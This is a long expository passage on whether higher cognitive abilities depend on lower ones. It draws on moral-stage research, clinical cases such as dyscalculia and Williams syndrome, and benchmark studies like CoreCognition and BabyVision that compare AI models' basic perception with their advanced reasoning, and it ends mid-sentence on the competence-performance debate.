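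Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, explain how Stage 4 could grow out of Stage 3. A person who is loyal to their own circle notices that everybody else is probably loyal to theirs. They then see the limits of judging everything by one circle's expectations and begin to think about the society that contains all the circles. Stage 4 keeps the Stage 3 idea as part of what it has to organise.

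James Rest, who studied the stages in 1973, held that a new stage transforms parts of the old one into something new, rather than replacing it or merely being added to it. This definition of hierarchy rules out two of Flavell's five relations. Rest tested both whether people understood each stage and whether they preferred it. Studies of this kind often ask people to put an argument into their own words. Somebody who could restate a Stage 4 argument but not a Stage 2 one would be a real example of a person who, like Ben, has the higher ability without the lower one.

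Lawrence Walker and two colleagues surveyed several such experiments in 1984. As Boom and colleagues report, people understood arguments no more than one stage above their own. They also tended to prefer higher-stage arguments and reject lower-stage ones. Walker's group pointed out that higher-stage arguments might use harder language. They controlled for this in their own experiment, which covered five stages, and still found the pattern.

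People can understand arguments from the stage above their own. If someone can accurately restate a Stage 4 argument but gives only Stage 3 reasons when asked about the Heinz dilemma, whether they have reached Stage 4 depends on the test. A researcher who measured one stage by comprehension and another by the reasons people give could easily make someone appear to have the higher stage without the lower one.

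In 1982 Walker tested whether children could be made to move through the stages of moral reasoning out of order. Some children heard arguments from one stage above their own, others from two stages above or one below, and he later scored their reasoning again. The children who changed moved up by a single stage, even if they had heard arguments from two stages up. Because they could have skipped a stage but didn't, the result supports acquisition dependence within moral reasoning better than studies of adding and multiplying do. It does not rule out that someone might skip a stage after years in very different surroundings.

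Boom and colleagues thought that studies of the order in which people reach the stages were mostly irrelevant to hierarchy, so they instead asked whether people recognise the higher stages as better. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students sets of nine statements, which ranged from Stage 1 to Stage 5 and included the steps in between. One set gave reasons why Heinz should not steal the drug, and another gave reasons why he should. The students sorted each set from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the choice. The researchers kept the statements in a set to roughly equal length, and sentence complexity had no significant correlation with stage.

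Individual students' answers varied a lot, but Kohlberg's order fitted them best. The students agreed more about the lower stages than the higher ones, and the clear ordering extended further up the scale in groups with more developed moral reasoning. One would expect this if people can judge the stages they have passed through but have trouble telling apart those they haven't reached.

The sorting results suggest that people still understand earlier reasons. Integration requires this, but it also requires that people still use those reasons within the new ones. A student who ranks "he might go to jail" as the most simplistic reason understands it but may no longer use it. That would be substitution, which Rest's definition excludes.

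The questionnaire evidence is also mixed. In 1978 Mark Davison and two colleagues analysed people's ratings of statements from Rest's questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, and found support for the order of the stages. When other researchers repeated the analysis with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative group of adults, they found no clear evidence of a specific order.

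### Children who miss the usual beginnings

Piaget traced thinking back to what infants do with their bodies. Many of his examples involve hands, such as grasping rattles, pulling blankets and lifting cups to find toys. If all later thinking depends on such practice, children who can't do these things should have serious difficulty thinking.

Kopp and Shaperman (1973), in *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy*, describe a boy born without limbs. Until he received an artificial arm at two and a half, he explored his surroundings by looking, listening, and batting and rolling objects with his head and trunk. At around three, he took a standard intelligence test and a test of sensorimotor abilities, and the researchers recorded his everyday speech. He was at or near the level for his age on most measures.

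The boy's results count against the acquisition claim that children must handle objects with their hands in infancy to develop normally up to the age of three. They can't show whether his abstract reasoning would later develop normally, because he had used the artificial arm for some months before the tests and nobody expects a three-year-old to reason about hypotheses. The results also don't affect component dependence, because naming a picture or forming a sentence doesn't include grasping anything.

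A larger group of children lacked the normal use of their limbs because of thalidomide, a drug that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960. In a study published in 1969, the Montreal psychologist Thérèse Gouin Décarie examined whether some of these children knew that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight, which Piaget considered the great achievement of infancy. Most of them had developed this understanding much as other children do. However, thalidomide often left a child with hands or fingers close to the shoulder, so many of the children could still touch and hold things to some extent. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than the case of the boy without limbs, but they make it less likely that his case was a fluke.

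Handling an object does seem to help infants with mental rotation. In *Touching Up Mental Rotation* (Moehring and Frick, 2013), some six-month-olds first handled an object, while others only watched it. The babies then saw either the object or its mirror image. Those who had handled the object looked significantly longer at the mirror image, which suggests that they noticed the difference. The babies who had only watched did not distinguish the two.

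The experiment and the boy's results are compatible. A baby who has held an object may be quicker to recognise it from a new angle, and a baby who never holds anything may learn to do this later by looking. In Flavell's terms this is mediation, in which the earlier ability helps a child develop the later one but isn't necessary for it. But the two studies measured different things, and the boy's test results don't show how well he could rotate an object in his mind at six months or at three years.

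Blind children show clearer delays. Yvette Hatwell, a French psychologist, reported in 1966 that children blind from birth were years behind sighted children on conservation and on putting objects in order of size. They did much better on problems she posed in words. Some later studies found smaller delays in conservation, or none, and blind children vary widely in how much opportunity they have had to explore.

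If Hatwell's delay is real, sight affects how soon children learn conservation, but it isn't strictly necessary, because the blind children eventually learned it. Their better results on verbal problems also weaken the cross-domain claim that verbal reasoning has to wait for equal skill with objects. But verbal reasoning may still need some experience with objects, which these children had gained through years of touching and moving things.

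Piaget's supporters can reply that, for all these children, thought grows out of the way actions fit together, and it doesn't matter much which part of the body performs them. A boy who rolls a ball away with his head and then rolls it back has reversed his action, just as a toddler does by walking to a chair and returning, which Piaget wrote as AB + BA = 0. Other actions or senses can therefore supply the same structure. Piaget explained the delay in blind children similarly. He thought that blindness makes it harder for infants to coordinate their actions from the start, and that language could not fully make up for this later.

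The reply is reasonable, but if any movement or sense will do, no child could count against the theory, because every child who survives infancy moves and perceives something. A Piagetian could avoid this problem by saying beforehand which substitutes are good enough and how much delay a poor one should cause. For example, the theory might predict that a blind baby who gets many chances to reach for noisy toys will learn conservation earlier than one who gets few. Until someone makes such predictions, the claim of acquisition dependence on action in general survives mainly because nobody can test it on a child who has never acted.

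### When someone loses the lower ability later

People who learned both abilities and then lost the lower one provide a stronger test of integration. Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke (1995), in *Impaired Arithmetic Facts But Intact Conceptual Knowledge*, describe a young, highly educated man who had a bone marrow transplant followed by extensive radiation and chemotherapy. Afterwards he had severe trouble with basic arithmetic and could not solve problems such as 2 + 3. But he could still work with algebraic expressions, understood complicated word problems very well, and knew the principles of arithmetic perfectly, applying them in various tasks.

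In the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, adding two numbers is an order 7 task, using variables is order 9, and solving for an unknown is order 10. The patient therefore did well on tasks at least two orders above one he failed, which is close to Ben's pattern. A slip can't explain this, because his difficulty with sums was severe and came from an illness. A general loss of mental power can't explain it either, because it should have affected the complicated word problems before 2 + 3.

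The result is less strange given that arithmetic draws on several kinds of knowledge. Psychologists distinguish between facts people know by heart, such as 2 × 4 = 8, general rules, such as that adding zero changes nothing, procedures, such as carrying, and an understanding of what the operations mean. Somebody can know that 48 + 37 equals 37 + 48 without knowing that either comes to 85. Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues concluded that conceptual knowledge is an independent part of the system people use to calculate.

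This weakens the claim that algebra as a whole contains arithmetic as a whole, which is easy to confuse with component dependence. Rearranging x + 3 = 5 into x = 5 − 3 requires understanding how addition and subtraction undo each other, but it doesn't require any stored sums. To finish the problem and write x = 2, the patient still has to get the answer to 5 − 3 somehow. Component dependence holds for that last step, even if it doesn't hold for the rest.

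The patient's case is not evidence against acquisition dependence, because he was highly educated before he fell ill and had presumably learned arithmetic long before algebra. It shows that a person can keep the higher ability after losing part of the lower one, but leaves open whether anyone could learn algebra without having known any arithmetic. This also limits what the case can show about an AI model that handles algebra but fails at simple arithmetic, although it is one of the closest human parallels.

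A stage theorist could reply that the patient had not lost the lower ability, because he still understood addition and the illness had only taken away the stored answers. This reply has some force, but it implies that "can add" covers at least two abilities, and that a person can lose one and keep the other. A theorist who puts addition at a single order therefore needs to specify which ability they mean. If they mean understanding, the patient had it, and a test of simple sums would wrongly indicate that he didn't. If they mean getting the right answer, he had lost it but kept a higher ability.

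Two of the same researchers, Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke, described roughly the reverse case in 1997. Their patient could still produce multiplication facts but no longer understood arithmetic. If someone appears to multiply without being able to add, Brainerd would blame the addition test, the multiplication test or both. Here the multiplication test is more likely at fault, since reciting "six sevens are forty-two" involves no adding. Many healthy adults also recall products this way, but unlike the patient, they could work out one they had forgotten.

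Other patients have lost multiplication and kept subtraction, or the other way round. A common explanation is that people store multiplication tables as strings of words but work out subtractions by thinking about quantities, so damage to one system can spare the other. These cases challenge Piaget's idea of a "structure of the whole", in which abilities at one level belong to a single system. They don't conflict with the fixed order of stages, because multiplication and subtraction are at roughly the same level.

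To test acquisition dependence, researchers would need someone who learned algebra without ever properly learning arithmetic facts. The obvious candidates are people with developmental dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with arithmetic that begins in childhood. Göbel, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia*, used subtraction and multiplication problems and brain scans to compare a 19-year-old student who had the condition with 18 people of the same age. This kind of case is more relevant to how people learn than one caused by an injury. But impaired retrieval doesn't mean that the student knew no facts at all, and comparing subtraction with multiplication can't show whether someone learned higher mathematics without them.

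### Fluent speech without spatial construction

Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing, is the most directly relevant case for cross-domain dependence. Many people with the condition speak fluently and have a good vocabulary for their overall level of ability, but find it very difficult to build or draw things. When they copy a simple pattern with coloured blocks, they may choose the right blocks but arrange them incorrectly. When they draw a bicycle, the wheels and pedals may be recognisable but scattered over the page.

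If language and spatial construction both relied on one system that grows stage by stage, people with Williams syndrome should not be so much better at language than at spatial construction. The syndrome is therefore good evidence against the strong cross-domain claim that fluent language requires a matching level of spatial skill. The gap isn't just due to the block test being harder for everyone, since many children with less developed language copy the patterns more accurately.

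The evidence is more limited if the higher ability is abstract argument. Most people with Williams syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. They usually start talking late, and their language is strong mainly compared with their other abilities. Fluent conversation is also not the same as arguing from evidence, and people with the syndrome don't generally reach the upper orders of the Model of Hierarchical Complexity. They show that someone can speak well without being able to arrange blocks, but not that someone can reason at order 10 without that ability.

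Williams syndrome is also compatible with a weaker form of cross-domain dependence, in which language needs a minimum of spatial understanding. People with the syndrome can see objects, recognise faces and move around, so none of them lacks spatial abilities entirely. Their speech also shows component dependence, because they make more mistakes with words for spatial relations, such as "above" and "behind", than one would expect from the rest of their vocabulary. To describe correctly where a cup is, a speaker has to work out where it is, and fluency in other subjects doesn't help with that.

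## Do AI models do better on advanced tasks than on basic ones?

Patients who can still do algebra but can no longer do simple sums are rare, so researchers usually study them one at a time. AI models are easier to study because a researcher can put the same questions to hundreds of them. But if a model gets 90% on one test and 60% on another, the second test may simply have harder questions. So a researcher also has to find out how people do on both tests and compare the model with them on each.

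### Twelve abilities from Piaget's periods

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, compared AI models' performance on basic and advanced tasks using a test called CoreCognition. The test is named after core knowledge, psychologists' term for early abilities concerning objects, space, number and other agents. Many psychologists think later reasoning builds on these abilities. Li and colleagues chose 12 abilities, sorted them into Piaget's periods and wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, with more than 95 for each ability. They left out the preoperational period because they see it mainly as a transition.

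The questions are based on well-known experiments with children. In one video about permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to say where the ball is. All the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false. Because a model might tend to pick the first option, the researchers repeated each question with the options in every rotated order and calculated the share of correct answers.

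They tested 230 models, or 219 in some analyses, after dropping those that kept giving unusable answers. Each model answered under 11 prompts (the instructions that accompany a question). They also collected answers from 20 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The table gives the percentage of right answers for people and for two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o usually answers straight away, while o1 works through a problem in writing first.

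| Piaget's period | Ability | What it involves | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary | Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity | Knowing that a partly hidden object is one connected thing | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Sensorimotor | Permanence | Knowing that a hidden object still exists | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
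| Sensorimotor | Spatiality | Understanding where things are in relation to each other | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy | Knowing that a distant thing only looks smaller | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | Predicting how things fall and move | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective taking | Working out what someone else sees | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
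| Concrete operational | Conservation | Knowing that an amount survives a change of shape | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchical relation | Sorting things into classes and subclasses | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | Working out what someone wants | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | Working out how a mechanism behaves | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
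| Formal operational | Tool use | Choosing and using objects to reach a goal | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

People did about equally well throughout, averaging 84% on the sensorimotor abilities, 86% on the concrete operational ones and 87% on the formal operational ones. GPT-4o averaged 71%, 57% and 87%, and o1 averaged 70%, 71% and 90%. Both models did at least as well as people on the formal operational abilities but at least 13 points worse on the others. The widest gap was GPT-4o's 49-point deficit in perspective taking. But GPT-4o did worse on the concrete operational abilities than on the sensorimotor ones, so its scores did not rise with each stage.

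Li and colleagues conclude that models consistently do worse on the basic abilities, but 8 of the 30 models in their published table average lower on the formal abilities than on the sensorimotor ones. Seven of those eight score 24% to 35% on understanding intentions, while every other model in the table scores above 50%. The seven also do far better than most other models on perspective taking. Their scores would look much more ordinary if the seven rows listed the abilities in a different order, so the table may contain an error.

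The human average is also inconsistent. The table gives 86.98%, but the gaps between people and models in the text match only an average of 90.82%. With the table's figure, o1 is about 12 points behind people overall, rather than 16.

Another problem is the adjustment for guessing. Some abilities have more true-or-false questions than others, so Li and colleagues divided each score by the score expected from guessing. A model that gets 80% on two-option questions then scores 1.6 (80 ÷ 50), while one that gets 60% on four-option questions scores 2.4 (60 ÷ 25). Abilities tested with more four-option questions will tend to look stronger, because the highest possible score on those questions is 4 instead of 2. The researchers found a similar rise towards the formal abilities without this adjustment, so their main result doesn't depend on it.

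All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The scores are still useful for judging whether the test supports a claim about stages.

### Is using a tool more advanced than finding a hidden toy?

In Piaget's example, an infant early in the second year of life uses a tool by pulling a blanket to get a toy. But Li and colleagues place tool use in the period that begins at age 11 or 12. One of their own examples is knowing that a door handle is for pushing or pulling, which children learn as toddlers.

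The stage at which Li and colleagues place understanding intentions has the same problem. Their example is seeing someone reach for a cup and understanding that the person wants a drink. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed babies a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, which suggests they had noticed which toy the person wanted. Li and colleagues write that a full understanding of intentions matures at around age 12, but some of the research they cite for this is about false belief. Most children understand by about age five that someone can believe something untrue.

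The mature ability is arguably much more than the infant's. An adult can tell from a colleague's glance at the clock that they want to leave a meeting, and no baby can. But object permanence has harder forms too, and following a ball through several swaps of identical cups takes more than knowing that hidden things exist. Li and colleagues assigned a period to each ability, so an easy question about a door handle counts as formal operational and a hard one about cups counts as sensorimotor. The Model of Hierarchical Complexity avoids this problem by assigning an order to each task.

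The choice greatly affects the result. If tool use and intentions move to the sensorimotor group, mechanical reasoning is the only formal ability left. GPT-4o then averages 76% on the early abilities and 78% on mechanical reasoning, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to one. For o1, it shrinks from 21 points to nine. These scores are therefore little evidence that GPT-4o was better at later-developing abilities in general. Regrouping the abilities doesn't explain the models' low scores on permanence and perspective taking, which people didn't have.

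The type of question could account for part of those low scores. Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than the ones psychologists use with young children, and no children took the test, so a model that fails them may still manage something a two-year-old can do. The tool-use questions also need only pictures, while nearly all the permanence questions need a video or a series of images. A model that receives only a few frames of a video can easily miss the moment when two cups change places. The researchers found the same general pattern when they checked picture and video questions separately, but fewer than ten permanence questions used a single picture, which is too few to separate difficulty with permanence from difficulty with video.

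### Do the basic abilities support the advanced ones?

If advanced abilities in AI models depend on basic ones, models that are good at the basic ones should also be good at the advanced ones. Li and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between every pair of abilities across the models. A correlation of 1 means the models' scores on two abilities lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means the scores have no linear relationship.

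Several of the advanced abilities had correlations above 0.65 with one another. Permanence, spatiality, continuity, perspective taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities, often below 0.4. Hierarchical relation behaved like a formal ability, which fits the late age that Brainerd reported for class inclusion. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack the scaffolding that basic abilities provide in human development.

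This goes further than the correlations allow. Unreliable tests produce weak correlations even when two abilities are closely related. The correlation that a researcher observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where a perfectly reliable test has a reliability of 1. Suppose the true correlation between permanence and mechanical reasoning is 0.7, but the permanence test is hard and its reliability is only 0.4. If the other test's reliability is 0.9, the researcher will see a correlation of 0.7 × √0.36 = 0.42. Many models scored around 50% or lower on permanence, so guessing may well have affected their results.

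Two abilities can also be weakly correlated when one requires the other. Nearly all adults know that hidden objects still exist, so this knowledge can't predict which of them are good at algebra, even if nobody could learn algebra without it. This explanation is less likely for the models, whose object permanence scores varied much more than adults' would, but low correlations alone still can't refute acquisition dependence.

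Li and colleagues then compared models' scores on the 12 abilities with their scores on 26 other public tests and nine abilities from the SEED-Bench collection. This time, scores on all the abilities except perspective taking and intuitive physics predicted how well a model did on the other tests. None of the 12 did much to predict scores on ChartQA, a test of reading charts.

The two results can both be true, although they look contradictory, because two abilities can each help to predict the same test without predicting each other. For example, if permanence and mechanical reasoning each had a correlation of 0.6 with some public test, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

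Li and colleagues' conclusions are harder to reconcile. They take the weak correlations to mean that models reach advanced abilities without a proper foundation, but they also take the links with public tests as support for the view that higher reasoning needs that foundation. If the models did manage without it, it wasn't essential for them. A simpler explanation for the links is that better-trained models usually do better on almost everything. The 12 abilities also include mechanical reasoning and tool use, so part of the result is that advanced abilities predict other advanced abilities. And SEED-Bench includes questions about counting and locating objects, which are not especially advanced.

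Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models do better. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that developers adjust during training. They plotted each ability against size and fitted a straight line, whose slope shows how much the ability improves with size. For seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete abilities, the slope was significantly flatter than for the formal ones. Perspective taking got worse as models grew. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models are more biased towards describing a scene from the camera's position.

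The slopes show that size alone did little for these abilities in the models of the time, but they don't rule out other ways to improve them. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the lines mainly describe open models with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, which also differ in their training data. Models that reason in writing did no better than their ordinary counterparts on 10 of the 12 abilities. The only change to the prompt that helped was a short explanation of the ability being tested, which raised accuracy by over 6%. A model that improves when told what conservation is must already have had some of the relevant knowledge.

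### Forty-five questions with their answers reversed

A model can choose the right answer because it has seen many similar pictures with that answer. Li and colleagues tried to detect this with a method they call concept hacking. They altered 45 of their questions, keeping the wording but making the original right answer wrong. For example, a long bridge looks narrower at the far end, but somebody with perceptual constancy knows that its width stays the same. In an altered picture where the bridge really does narrow, the same question needs the opposite answer.

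| Original question | Reversed question | How Li and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | The model relies on a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the core knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the core knowledge |

Most models scored above chance on both versions but below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. One group of models, which included GPT-4o, did well on the original questions and worse than chance on the reversed ones. One would expect this from a model that has learned that bridges don't narrow and no longer checks the picture. Another group had the opposite results. A model that always judges width by appearance will say that both bridges narrow, so it will be wrong about the ordinary bridge and right about the altered one.

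These comparisons are the study's best evidence that a high score can overstate what a model understands. However, a model that guessed between two answers would get both versions right a quarter of the time, and would seem to have core knowledge on those pairs. With only 45 pairs, a guesser could easily score between about 35% and 65% on either version. The researchers also claim that larger models show more shortcuts and deficits instead of better understanding, but they found no straightforward relation between size and the results on the pairs, and both groups included large and small models.

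The same doubt applies to the advanced abilities. A model could get 98% on tool use by knowing that hammers go with nails, without being able to tell whether a particular hammer is in reach. Reversed questions could test this, but there are only 45 pairs across 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four per ability.

### Why a text-only test gave the opposite result

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also based its questions on Piaget and concluded that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, performed like a 20-year-old. The 1,220 multiple-choice questions tested ten abilities using only text. GPT-4's average score fell as the tasks became more advanced, from 97% on the first of Piaget's four periods to 93% on the second, 83% on the third and 73% on the fourth. In CoreCognition, by contrast, GPT-4o scored highest on the formal abilities.

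These percentages already allow for guessing. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) points, so random guessing scores zero on average and a perfect score is always 100%. This compares questions with different numbers of options more fairly than dividing by the guessing rate.

To turn the scores into ages, the researchers gave a shorter version to 207 people aged 6 to 20 and kept the 141 questionnaires that had taken at least ten minutes. They then fitted a formula to most of these results:

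age = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ + b,

where A₁ to A₄ are the scores for the four periods, b is a constant and the weights w₁ to w₄ are in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. For the people they had set aside to check the formula, the predicted ages followed the real ages closely, with a correlation of 0.94.

The formula works well for people, whose abilities tend to improve together, but it is a poor way to assign a stage to a model. It adds up the four scores, so a strong result in one period can make up for a weak one in another, which Piaget's theory doesn't allow. GPT-4 got 59% on planning, where adults got 96%, and the formula still gave it an age of 20. Adults got an age of 21.5, and the oldest people used to build the formula were 20, so "age 20" means little more than a result near the top of the scale.

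The two studies disagree mainly because they give the same names to different tasks. To test whether a model understands that objects persist, Wang and colleagues ask whether a ball on a table is still there when a cloth covers it, which a model can answer from what it has read. Li and colleagues show a film of cups changing places, and the model has to follow the right one. Another of the earliest questions in CogLM, Wang and colleagues' test, is what colour snow is. They left out reflexes and sensorimotor skills because most models at the time could handle only text.

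CogLM and CoreCognition also define advanced tasks differently. CogLM's formal tasks cover deduction, relations between statements, and planning, while CoreCognition's cover intentions, mechanisms and tools. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at deduction but poor at planning, although CogLM puts both in the same period, so even its results on advanced tasks don't place it at a single level.

Together, the results suggest that models in 2024 had considerable verbal knowledge about objects but often failed to use it on visual tasks. The blind children Hatwell studied had a milder and mostly temporary form of the same difficulty in applying verbal knowledge.

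### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but has had very little time to refine abstract reasoning. Seeing feels easy to people because they are unaware of the processing it requires.

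On this view, machines have no reason to acquire abilities in the same order as children. A baby is born with eyes and a brain that evolution has prepared for learning about objects, and it learns to argue much later. A language model starts with text, which contains millions of arguments but little about where a ball goes when it rolls behind a chair, because people rarely bother to explain that. A stage theorist can accept this and still think that children have to learn in a fixed order.

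Li and colleagues propose that a lack of core knowledge explains the paradox. This nearly restates the paradox, which already describes a lack of basic abilities. Moravec's evolutionary explanation does give a reason for the lack, but he was describing what engineers found hard with the methods they had, and better methods could make those tasks easier.

### How far have newer models closed the gap?

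At the start of 2026, models were still far behind people on simple visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave 388 of these puzzles to 11 leading models and to 16 adults with university degrees. It took its types of puzzle from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and excluded pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the adults, the best model (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the whole test and on some of the counting and spatial puzzles.

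| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Count the copies of a pattern | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 |
| Count the clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Picture an object from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Predict the result of folding paper | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
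| All 388 puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

The mistakes suggest that the models were turning pictures into descriptions and reasoning about the descriptions. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person can follow each line by eye, but Gemini described the routes in words, switched lines where two crossed, and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. Counting the blocks in a pile requires working out which blocks the others hide, and a short description of the pile leaves that out. Models did better on puzzles with a clear rule, such as a pattern that rotates by the same amount at each step.

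Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group, all from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, a difference of about four puzzles. The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini, which failed half the test, so Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly can't be true of the whole test. Some of the puzzles are well beyond babies, since even adults got only 78% of the answers right when they had to work out how a cube unfolds.

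Larger models scored only modestly higher, as in CoreCognition. Within Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6% and one with 235 billion scored 22.2%.

By July 2026, the scores were much higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of its new model, reports results for five models on the same test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The best model was within four points of Chen's adults, compared with a gap of 44 points in January.

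But the models in July could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of an image, measure distances in it or trace a line pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues describe no such tool in their tests, and Moonshot AI gives no BabyVision scores without it. For ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, the announcement gives scores with and without the tool, and most roughly doubled with it. A good part of the improvement on BabyVision could therefore come from the programs. The rest may come from better vision or from practice, since Chen and colleagues made their puzzles public in January and later models may have trained on them or similar ones. Five Moonshot AI employees had also helped to create BabyVision, although two competitors' models did better on it than the company's own.

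Other tests suggest that models still have trouble with simple perception. PerceptionBench is Moonshot AI's own test of the most basic visual abilities. The table compares its results with those on MathVision, a set of math competition problems that come with diagrams.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with Python | 85.7 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| PerceptionBench | 58.5 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
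| MathVision, without Python | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| ZeroBench, without Python | 23.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| ZeroBench, with Python | 41.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 |

The same models solve nearly all the competition problems but miss about two in five of the elementary perception questions. Less is publicly known about PerceptionBench than about BabyVision, and without a human score, we can't tell how much of the error rate is due to hard questions. The ZeroBench figures are generous because a model gets credit if at least one of its five attempts is right, much as Commons credits a person with a stage for completing a task at least once.

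The newest models have advanced much further in mathematics without pictures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, first released in September 2026, scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that few mathematicians could solve outside their own specialities. Moonshot AI's comparison came out before Astra, so it doesn't show how well a model this good at mathematics does on children's puzzles.

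Kimi K3 solved 94% of the competition problems, including those with diagrams, without any tools, but it is still weak at counting. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells image-recognition software, gives it a score of 46.0 for counting and gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6. Both models did much better at identifying what was in a picture, where Kimi K3 scored 81.3 and Gemini scored 100. The counting pictures may be difficult for people too, but Gemini's result shows that a model can get many more of them right than Kimi K3 did.

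## Are the basic abilities missing, or does the test hide them?

A model that gives the wrong number of objects in a picture may be unable to count, or it may be able to count but have failed to make out the objects or misread the question. The lower ability is missing only in the first case, so a stage theorist needs to know which happened.

Psychologists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it is able to do, from its performance, which is what it does under the conditions of a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

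### Taking the obstacle away

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare machines with humans should distinguish performance from competence, as child psychologists do. Babies seem to expect unsupported things to fall, because when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys, but this may be only because they can't control their hands well.

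Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but that may be because its vocal tract is unsuited to the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

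Firestone applies the same approach to programs that label pictures. One such program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone found that people who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers this failure real because he found no difference between the networks and people in eyesight, answer options or instructions that could explain it. Those networks were much simpler than today's multimodal models.

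One of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many networks classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, the networks used shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape before but didn't need to. But the new training may have created that ability rather than revealed it. To find out what a model can already do, researchers have to change the test without changing the model.

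Human performance needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, the adults who took BabyVision sometimes made mistakes when working out how a cube unfolds, a task a critic might assume any adult can do.

### The same dispute about children

Piaget's critics said for decades that his tests hid what children knew. In the usual test of number conservation, an adult lines up two equal rows of counters, asks whether they have the same number, spreads out one row and asks again. A child may conclude that the adult wants a different answer the second time. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear mess up the row instead, as if by accident. Many more children between four and six then said the number was still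 the same.

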